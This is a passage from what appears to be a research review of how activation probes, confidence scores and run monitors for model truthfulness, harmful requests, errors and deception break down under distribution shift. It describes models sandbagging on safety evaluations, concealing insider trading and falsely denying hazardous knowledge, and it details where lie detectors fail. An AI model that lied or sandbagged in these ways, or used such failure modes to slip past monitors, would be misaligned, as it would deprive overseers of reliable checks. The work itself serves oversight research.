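|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
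| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
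| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe, with forced wrong answers in training | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only one earlier version of the probe passes the compliance test, and it gets persona belief exactly backwards, so its score of 0.96 is not a reason to trust it. Six of the nine earlier versions score at least 0.86 on the easy persona test, so a high score on that kind of test is weak evidence that a probe works.

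The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. Its training data differ from those of the chat-reply probe mainly in one added format, in which a system prompt tells the model to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly. The probe is trained on both answers, labelled by whether they are correct. The correct answer violates the instruction and is also unlikely, because the model puts more than 99 per cent of the probability on the wrong one. This format supplies the contrasting data that the theory requires, and it raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00.

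The new probe was trained to ignore likelihood and compliance, so its perfect scores on both are unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence because its training included no personas. In the persona tests, the score under a shared prompt rose from 0.89 to 0.98, and the new probe always scored at least 0.90 on two Gemma models.

I would not read too much into the names of the confounders, though. The same-prompt persona test also sets truth against compliance, since a model playing a flat-earther disobeys the prompt if it says the Earth is round. Yet in the table, the probe with the worst compliance score, 0.03, has the best persona score of all the earlier probes, 0.90. This probe therefore cannot be following a single feature that covers both obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests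 but scored 0.17 on the same-prompt persona test, so some other, unidentified confounder is affecting it.

An AUROC near zero also shows only which of two conflicting features affects the probe's score more. The probe may still carry plenty of information about truth that the other feature outweighs.

### Harmful requests and the way people phrase them

Probes for harmful requests can fail in a similar way when the choice of public datasets creates a misleading correlation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven open models, using one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0 and 43 per cent of harmful requests from two unfamiliar datasets.

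These results use a fixed threshold, but for at least one model the ranking was also wrong, so moving the threshold would not be enough. A classifier on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in a new dataset and none of the harmful requests in another, so its highest scores went to harmless prompts.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then changed only the phrasing of the harmless versions, the classifiers correctly passed 83 to 100 per cent of them. Alarming words also had an effect. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of a set of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

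A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to activations, scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original datasets. The original test therefore could not distinguish a probe that detected harm from one that detected phrasing, although this result does not prove that the probes used the same cues as the classifier. Any developer can run this check in minutes before trusting a probe.

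When asked directly whether standard prompts were harmful, three of the models answered correctly 96 to 100 per cent of the time, including on the two datasets where the probes had failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models contain the relevant knowledge but the probes fail to use it. This is the best evidence so far for preferring a behavioural signal to a probe under this kind of shift. However, the researchers did not ask the models the same question about the "bread" prompts, the hardest cases, which would show whether the models also rely on phrasing.

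### The wrong feature, or a different encoding

A probe can fail in a new environment because it learned the wrong feature. It can also fail because the model represents the same concept differently there, so a direction that worked in the source environment no longer does. More varied training data can fix the first problem, because a single direction works in every environment and training can find it. In the second case, no single direction works everywhere, so the developer needs several probes or a way to tell which environment an input comes from.

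Karlekar and colleagues built artificial cases of both kinds, using real GPT-2 activations as background noise. In some, one direction determined the label in every environment. In others, the two environments had conflicting directions with no useful part in common, so requiring invariance did harm. In these cases, invariant risk minimisation scored 36 per cent on the reversed test, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary probe and 96 per cent for CARE with the correct residual and a penalty on differences in loss.

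They also proposed the swap test to tell the cases apart. It gives each input the residual that belongs to the other environment and measures how much accuracy drops. Accuracy stays the same if it depends only on the shared direction, and falls sharply if the encodings differ. The test gave the right answer on the artificial data, where the truth was known. It would need care on real tasks, because a residual may carry the environment's base rate instead of a different encoding, as the agreement residuals on Gemma-2B apparently did. Swapping would then change accuracy even without a difference in encoding.

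The proof that CARE recovers the two parts assumes that positive and negative labels are equally common within each environment, but in the agreement experiment they were split 95 to 5. The theorem therefore covers different encodings but not the misleading correlation that the main experiment tests.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Adding some styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probe had never seen. A direction that ignores style must therefore have already existed, but nothing in the original training data favored it. Training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, although larger models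 had seemed more fragile.

However, probes trained on one kind of deception transferred poorly to other kinds, which the study attributed to the geometry of the activations rather than a poor choice of layer. A single dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This suggests that deception has several encodings, but it is not conclusive, because the datasets for different kinds of deception also differ in topic and prompt, and the probes could be detecting those differences.

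Other work on deception is split in the same way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that picking the best single probe improved AUROC over a baseline by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for picking the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight. This supports the view that models encode different types of deception differently. On the other side, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that the directions a probe weights most heavily seem to carry surface features of the source data, while weaker directions carry the contrast more abstractly. A language model read examples of what each direction responded to and picked the directions that looked general. Probes restricted to those directions closed 78 per cent of the gap to the best achievable selection on reports of insider trading, but only 25 per cent on sandbagging, where a model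 deliberately underperforms.

I suspect that most of the dramatic collapses happen because the probe learned the wrong features, since a little varied data so often repairs them, and that the smaller remaining losses happen because the model encodes the same concept differently in different environments. To settle this, someone would need to train one probe on plenty of labelled data from every environment and measure how far it falls short of separate probes for each environment, which nobody has done yet.

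### Correlations that the model has learned

In the experiments so far, the model contained the right information but the probe failed to detect it. A misleading correlation can also be in the language model's training data, where it affects the model's answers and confidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced such correlations in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They are a different group from the one that studied harmful requests.

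One study created 20,000 fictional people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A setting ρ controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, which was never at ρ = 0 and nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9. The study then tried to detect the models' made-up answers with perplexity and entropy, which measure how unsure a model is about its words, and with a score based on attention patterns and a linear probe.

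Every kind of detector got worse as ρ rose, and most were poor at ρ = 0.9. The same happened with an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model that was taught about the invented people. Training the models to say "I don't know" about strangers also became less effective as ρ rose. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant than models with 100 million.

This case complicates the idea that causal features make safe signals. The surname causes the model's answer, in that changing it would change the output, but it does not cause the person's birthplace. A probe fitted to the features behind the answer would therefore predict the output well but be of little use for judging whether the output is true.

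Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why confidence fails. In their simplified setting, labels are 1 or −1, and in one region of the inputs 99 per cent are 1, so the average label there is 0.98. Any model in the class they study that generalises well will output close to 0.98 for new inputs in the region, including inputs it has learned nothing about. A rule that flags answers with confidence below some threshold misses those inputs unless the threshold is above 0.98. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check because its confidence would drop to zero on new inputs, but it would also be useless on them.

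For real models, the strength of the correlation had to be estimated from how often the people and things named in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When this frequency was higher, GPT-5 and other models reported more confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and answered more consistently over ten attempts. On two open models, every detector, including the linear probe, became less accurate as the frequency rose, and most were barely better than chance on the questions where it was highest.

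The SimpleQA evidence is weaker than the evidence from planted correlations, because questions whose subjects often appear together may differ in other ways, such as how famous the subjects are. But it supports the same conclusion, and it is unclear whether varied probe data would help. If a model gives a wrong guess based on a surname the same high confidence as a fact it has learned, sampling it ten times will produce the same wrong answer each time, and only a check against something outside the model will reveal the error.

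## Experiments on predicting a model's answers and errors

A planted correlation shows what happens when one known feature misleads a probe. In ordinary use, a developer who wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't know which feature will mislead the probe. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the same five tasks to compare how well they could predict whether a model's answers were correct from its output confidence, from ordinary probes and from features that interventions had shown to affect the answer.

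### Finding a variable by swapping it

Their clearest example is the indirect-object task. The model is given a text in which Anna and Ben were working at a shop and Anna decided to give a book to someone. It must output the name mentioned only once, Ben. Earlier research suggested that models do this in two steps, first computing whether the answer is the first or the second name and then copying the name in that position.

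An interchange intervention tests this account. It uses a second prompt, in which Carla and David were working at an office and David decided to give away a pen, so the answer is Carla, the first name. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the Anna prompt while overwriting part of the model's activation with the same part from the Carla prompt. If that part holds only the position, the answer should change from Ben to Anna, not to Carla, because the swap carried over "first" rather than a name.

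The position may be spread over many entries of the activation, so the experimenter has to search for it. Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions, that carries the variable. The swap is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r_base and r_source are the activations from the two prompts, and the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. QᵀQ keeps the component along those directions, and I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. An optimiser adjusts Q, but not the model's weights, to make the predicted name more likely after each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

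Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For the indirect-object task, they used a 256-dimensional subspace in layers 9 to 12, at the token where the repeated name appears a second time.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation uses the same swap to score a new answer. Suppose a model is given a prompt with unfamiliar names and answers with the first one. The developer inserts the position component from that run into, say, 20 familiar prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the model then picks the first name in 19 of them, the score is 0.95. If it picks the first name in only 11, the position was unclear, and the original answer probably came from some other process.

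The simulation copies only the position component from the test prompt and takes everything else from familiar prompts, so the rest of the model works on inputs that it handles well. This protects the simulation, unlike an ordinary probe, from odd phrasing that may disturb the output probabilities or the activation at the last token.

The method requires the position that the test answer implies, and Huang and colleagues allow the developer to get it in two ways. The developer can take it from the model's answer, which needs no answer key, but then a model that computed the wrong position clearly would get a high score for a wrong answer. The developer can also work it out from the test prompt, but anyone who can do that already knows the right name and could mark the answer directly.

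Value probing takes less computation. The developer trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's values, here "first" and "second", and uses the probability of the more likely value as the score. An activation halfway between the two gets a score near 0.5. However, a linear classifier with two classes gives its highest probabilities far from its boundary, so a very unusual activation can also score highly.

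### Ten changes of input

Huang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the indirect-object task and four others: deciding whether a price lies in a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They fitted every method on the original prompts and tested it on two altered versions of each task, ten shifts in all. They chose alterations that made the model less accurate but left the rule for a right answer unchanged. Half of the answers in each test set were wrong.

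Chinese names lowered the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task from 98 to 83 per cent, and a rephrased template lowered it to 71 per cent. The AUROC of a probe at the last token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607 with Chinese names and to 0.444, worse than chance, with the rephrased template. Confidence in the first output tokens fell from 0.935 to 0.767 and 0.650, respectively. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the original prompts and 0.997 with Chinese names.

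It had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten shifts. The table gives results for seven of the ten.

| Task and change | Confidence, first tokens | Confidence, answer tokens | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.544 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
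| City's country, Japanese template | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| City's country, different examples | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased template | 0.739 | 0.491 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Comparing the two probe columns is the fairest test of causal features, because both probes are trained on the same correctness labels and differ only in where they read. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the columns barely differ because the causal variable is at the last token. In the other three tasks, reading the causal variable improved AUROC on all six shifts, by 0.11 on average. Part of the gap on the indirect-object task may come from a change in how the prompt ends. The original prompt ends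 with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, while both altered versions end with "Answer:", so the last-token probe was tested on a different ending as well as different names.

But a probe can do worse under distribution shift even when it reads a causal variable. The probe on the position variable fell from 0.914 to 0.806 with Chinese names. With the rephrased template it fell to 0.665, below the 0.749 of a probe on background features. Value probing of the same variable scored only 0.611 with Chinese names. Since counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 on the same names, much of its advantage must come from using the rest of the model to process the variable, and less from the variable being causal.

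In the city task, first-token confidence predicted errors less well as the shift grew. The original prompt gives one example of a city and its country before the question, while the altered prompts in one experiment gave two, both from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate and first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the AUROC to 0.693. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 across all seven countries tested.

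### Where confidence wins, and what simulation costs

Confidence was the best signal for longer Harry Potter passages, at 0.931 compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. It roughly tied for best on the Japanese city template and the rephrased Harry Potter prompt, and was slightly ahead on the original exam questions, at 0.810 compared with 0.785.

A developer with only source data would have had no basis for choosing between first-token and answer-token confidence. The two scored almost the same on the original Harry Potter prompts, at 0.682 and 0.664 respectively. Answer-token confidence was far better on longer passages, but on the rephrased prompt it was at chance, while first-token confidence scored 0.739.

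Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate an answer again for every familiar prompt. With 20 familiar prompts, a five-token answer takes 100 forward passes, compared with five for a confidence score. On the price task, where Huang and colleagues used up to 98 output tokens, 20 prompts would take up to 1,960 passes. They did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power. A probe on the prompt does not require the model to generate any tokens.

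The method also requires that someone has already worked out the mechanism. The MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the only step they are known to share is selecting an option by its position. That mechanism doesn't include the model's knowledge of algebra or law, which may be why simulation had no advantage on the original questions. The developer may also need rules for extracting the answer from the output. With the new currency symbol, comparing extracted yes-or-no answers gave an AUROC of 0.856, but comparing token probabilities gave only 0.624. But neither simulation nor value probing needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

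Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relation disappeared as that accuracy approached 1. Some early-layer representations controlled the output almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might represent an item's price correctly every time and fail only when comparing it with the limits. Swapping the price representation would change the answer, but the representation would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

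A developer choosing a causal feature for a monitor therefore needs one that sometimes goes wrong, and goes wrong when the answer does.

### Predicting success before the answer

Most developers have not worked out a mechanism, so they train a probe on the activation at the end of the question and hope that it captures something general. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this approach on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded activations before the model produced any output and built each probe from the difference between the average activations for questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions.

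They compared the probe with the confidence that the model stated in words, and with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Predictor | TriviaQA (source) | Birth years | Cities | Simple arithmetic | Olympic medals | GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
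| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.665 | 0.598 |
| Probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |

On TriviaQA, the question-text classifier beat the probe for the other five models. On birth years, cities, simple arithmetic and medals, the probe beat the question-text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that activations contain information about the model's knowledge that the question text does not. A developer who chose between the two by source accuracy would usually have picked the one that transferred worse. Stated confidence was mostly a weak predictor, but on simple arithmetic it beat the probe for the largest model.

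None of the probes transferred to GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, and more TriviaQA data did not help. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contain a usable signal, but the TriviaQA direction does not capture it. The model may represent success at reasoning differently from success at recall, or the GSM8K probes may have learned cues specific to that dataset, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect some of their other probes did.

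Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths and coding problems and varied how long the model reasons. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths, accuracy rose from 86.6 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 92.0 per cent at the high one, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They trained a new probe for each setting, so the fall in AUROC is not a failure to transfer. The activation before a long chain of reasoning seems to contain less information, at least in a form a linear probe can use, about whether the answer will be correct.

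The 0.64 is uncertain because it averages three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems. The model solved 93.3 per cent of those at the high setting, so a third of the average depends on about two failures. In a larger test on about 3,000 competition problems, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. But the correlation for a predictor that used only the words of the problem fell too, from 0.42 to 0.25, so some of the decline probably comes from the model failing less often and leaving less to predict.

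Across the same settings, probes for how hard humans find each problem scored an almost constant 0.83 to 0.84. A probe for human difficulty would therefore look stable even as it became less useful for predicting the model's own failures.

Even a moderately accurate probe can help choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent each problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost, and matched the best model's 92 per cent accuracy on one maths benchmark at about 70 per cent lower cost. They did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

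### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe that reads only the question can rank questions by difficulty, but even with better training it cannot tell which attempts at the same question will fail. If a model attempts a question ten times, the prompt and its activations are the same each time, so the probe gives every attempt the same score.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that monitors that watch an agent at work may get most of their apparent accuracy from task difficulty, even though they should also be able to use differences between runs. In their example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard one 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90,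 although it never looks at a run. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The usual pooled AUROC combines two quantities:

AUROC_pooled = w · AUROC_within + (1 − w) · AUROC_across

Here w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. In a benchmark with thousands of tasks, almost every pair compares different tasks. The largest w in the main datasets was 0.00068, so a monitor's ability to separate successful and failed runs of one task had almost no effect on its pooled score.

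On 80,036 runs of a coding agent built on three Llama models, the results were:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the task's failure rate for that model | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The later rows cover fewer runs because many had ended by then. With a stronger agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 turns, while the pooled score was about 0.67.

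Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs through two open models and trained linear probes on the hidden state after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. These probes were also weak at distinguishing failures from successes on the same task early in a run. For one of the models, there was only enough data to reliably detect a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, so a slight signal may exist.

The distinction affects how an operator should use a score. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping doubtful runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which tasks were hard was more useful, because the operator could use the budget on tasks the agent was likely to solve. But a monitor that relies on task difficulty will lose most of its pooled AUROC in a deployment where all the tasks are about equally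 hard.

### Error signals after the answer

Activations recorded after an answer can differ between attempts at the same question. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions, then showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. A probe predicted the model's verdict from the activation at the line break just after the answer, before the request to check it. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and whether the answer was right.

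The gap was larger on wrong answers alone (0.958 against 0.715). However, the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer. The model accepted 68 per cent of its wrong answers, so a monitor that repeated its verdict would miss most errors.

The probe captures more than question difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues sampled the model 20 times on each question to estimate how reliably it could answer. When they used this estimate and the behavioural signals to predict whether the model would change its answer, the AUROC was 0.919. Adding the probe raised it to 0.958.

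They then tested the probes across TriviaQA and MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The probe trained on MNLI predicted verdicts on TriviaQA well, with an AUROC of 0.934. The probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the probe trained on MNLI itself. A developer who had tested only the transfer from MNLI to TriviaQA would have wrongly concluded that the signal was general.

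The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.13), yet one of them transferred well. Nearly perpendicular probes therefore do not necessarily detect different things. This weakens any argument based only on angles, including one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make about their smaller datasets.

A probe for whether a changed answer would be right was weaker even before transfer. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.614 on wrong answers that the model changed, while the behavioural signals were at chance. It did not transfer usefully in either direction, scoring 0.547 and 0.477.

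Kumaran and colleagues used interventions to distinguish the token positions that affect the verdict from those that only carry information about it. When they corrupted the answer's tokens, the model lost almost all of its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activation at the line break recovered about 74 per cent of that ability, but restoring it at some later tokens recovered none, even though probes could decode the verdict there too.

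### What counts as a new dataset

Moving a probe to a new dataset usually changes the topic, the writing style and how the wrong answers were written all at once. Mishra and colleagues separated these changes in medical questions. AUROC fell by about 0.10 across writing styles, but by only 0.03 when they trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others. Their main probe, trained on an American licensing exam, lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on an Indian entrance exam, which left its AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60.

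The format of the questions does not explain the largest drop. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the American style, with the answers unchanged, changed the AUROC only from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the wrong options, which different exam writers make tempting in different ways, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, the probe partly learned how one group of exam writers makes wrong answers look plausible, and a deployed model's own mistakes may not resemble those answers.

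How much the new text appeared to differ from the training text was a poor predictor of whether the probe would fail. Patients' questions from an online forum looked less like the training exam than the other two exams did, yet the probe still scored 0.695 and 0.680 on them for the two larger models. It scored only 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones.

Mixing writing styles in the training data recovered about 0.06 of the AUROC lost to style changes. The confidence score P(True) was already more stable; it lost about 0.06 AUROC on the two larger models.

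In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined leading methods for detecting made-up content from a model's internal representations. The methods did well on RAGTruth, a standard dataset for this purpose, largely because of a spurious correlation in the data. Once the researchers controlled for it, the methods did no better than supervised linear probes. On new data, every method they analysed performed close to chance.

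The TriviaQA probes did much better on cities and birth years. The questions in those datasets all have short factual answers, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether the model had learned the fact. "Hallucination" covers many kinds of error, and there is no obvious reason for a detector trained on one mixture of them to work on another. A developer should probably expect a correctness signal to transfer between tasks that draw on the same ability, but should still test whether it does.

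### Predicting choices when the wording changes

Developers also want to predict what a model will choose when there is no correct answer, such as how it will divide money. They usually rely on behaviour alone, recording the model's choices on a set of prompts and assuming the pattern will hold elsewhere. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested that assumption with seven games from experimental economics. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses.

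The researchers wrote 40 versions of each game with the same payoffs but different wording. For example, a player might be "Participant 365" in one version and "Employee 47" in another. They fitted a linear regression to predict the model's choices from the payoff numbers in some versions, then applied it to a version they had not used for fitting. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of regression directly on the new version.

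They measured the difference by total variation distance. This is the largest amount by which the two regressions' averages could differ on any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the predicted and actual choices. A distance of zero means that the carried-over regression is as good as the local one on every such score.

The average distance was 0.349 over four models, and the games varied widely:

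| Game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.052 |
| Guessing game and two-player payoff tables | about 0.20 each |
| Contributing to a public good | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 |
| Giving money away, and trusting a partner | 0.525 each |

Predictions carried over well when the game was mostly arithmetic, but poorly when the wording could suggest fairness or cooperation. A predictor of a model's risk-taking may therefore stay accurate under a new prompt template that would make a predictor of its generosity unreliable.

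The distance is a worst-case measure and can exaggerate small differences. It sorts predictions into bins, so a regression that always predicts 4.9 and one that always predicts 5.1 could count as completely different if a bin boundary lies at 5. The differences look smaller on another of the study's measures, the increase in the share of variation explained when the regression also includes which wording the model had seen. That increase averaged only 0.076, or 0.034 when the model reasoned step by step before choosing.

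Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but the effect depended on the game. With explicit payoff tables, the distance fell by about 80 per cent. In the ultimatum game it rose by 21 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning expanded on any hints about fairness in the wording. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had distances of 0.049, 0.129 and 0.049 in the lottery, guessing and payoff-table games. Dong and colleagues did not test it on the four social games, where the other models did worst.

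These failures fit the earlier argument about discarded information, since the regression uses only the payoff numbers and ignores wording that also affects the model's choices. A predictor that used the whole prompt might do better, but the study tested neither such a predictor nor a probe. Its results are therefore evidence against predicting a model's choices from payoffs alone, and they don't show whether predictions from activations would transfer any better.

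## Tests of lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of deception

Developers worry most about lies that a capable model tells to hide a goal of its own, but labelled examples of these are scarce. Researchers therefore train detectors on lies they can produce on demand and test the detectors on other kinds.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) established the usual method for training activation probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes it, researchers insert the same simple statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's reply to two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the activations over all but the last five tokens of the reply. Those tokens are identical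 in both cases and end before the statement becomes true or false, so the probe has to detect how the prompt changed the model's state. The probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on more realistic tests, in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

The detector's threshold was less reliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and got 73 per cent after correcting it. The error would not have affected the AUROC.

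*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57 per cent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, but only 19 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. It read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts that Gemini had written. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal state, so it must have relied on cues in the text.

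The recipe also works much worse on some models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B and measured an average AUROC of 0.69 across ten datasets. The probe scored 0.98 when the model was explicitly told to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.52 on sandbagging, and 0.37 on factual questions where the model was under pressure to lie.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that some tests are easy because a probe can pass them by recognising an instruction to deceive in the system prompt. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on a dataset where, as in their training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. On role-play, where the answers also differed, the best probe scored 0.71.

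*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates instructed lies from spontaneous ones, which the model told without being instructed to. Its activation-based detectors ranked instructed lies above truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. On spontaneous lies, detectors trained on-policy, on text the model wrote itself, scored 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Off-policy detectors, trained on text from elsewhere, scored 0.54 and 0.53, so on-policy data recovered only part of the loss. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive test answers were spontaneous, which makes the estimate rough and means an overall score would have almost completely hidden the drop in performance on spontaneous lies.

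### From one kind of lie to another

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. According to *Did you lie?*, an activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities were both near chance in many of its settings.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several kinds of activation probe on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a separate collection of lies, using activations from two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary logistic probe. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the target dataset, using activations taken after a follow-up question.

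| Lie | Probe, one-fifth of the way through the model | Probe, two-thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user that it is human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying that it knows something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

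In the last row, the probes scored the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Kretschmar and colleagues had found the same reversal on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a false denial of hazardous knowledge has the opposite internal representation from a plain fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probes react to harmful content. That would also reverse the scores, because the lies in this dataset sound cautious while the honest answers admit to knowing something dangerous. *Did you lie?* also reports errors in the labels for this group of questions.

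Neither more flexible probes nor sparse autoencoder features solved the problem. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best option. The best single kind of lie to train on depended on the test set and the layer, so a developer could not have chosen it in advance.

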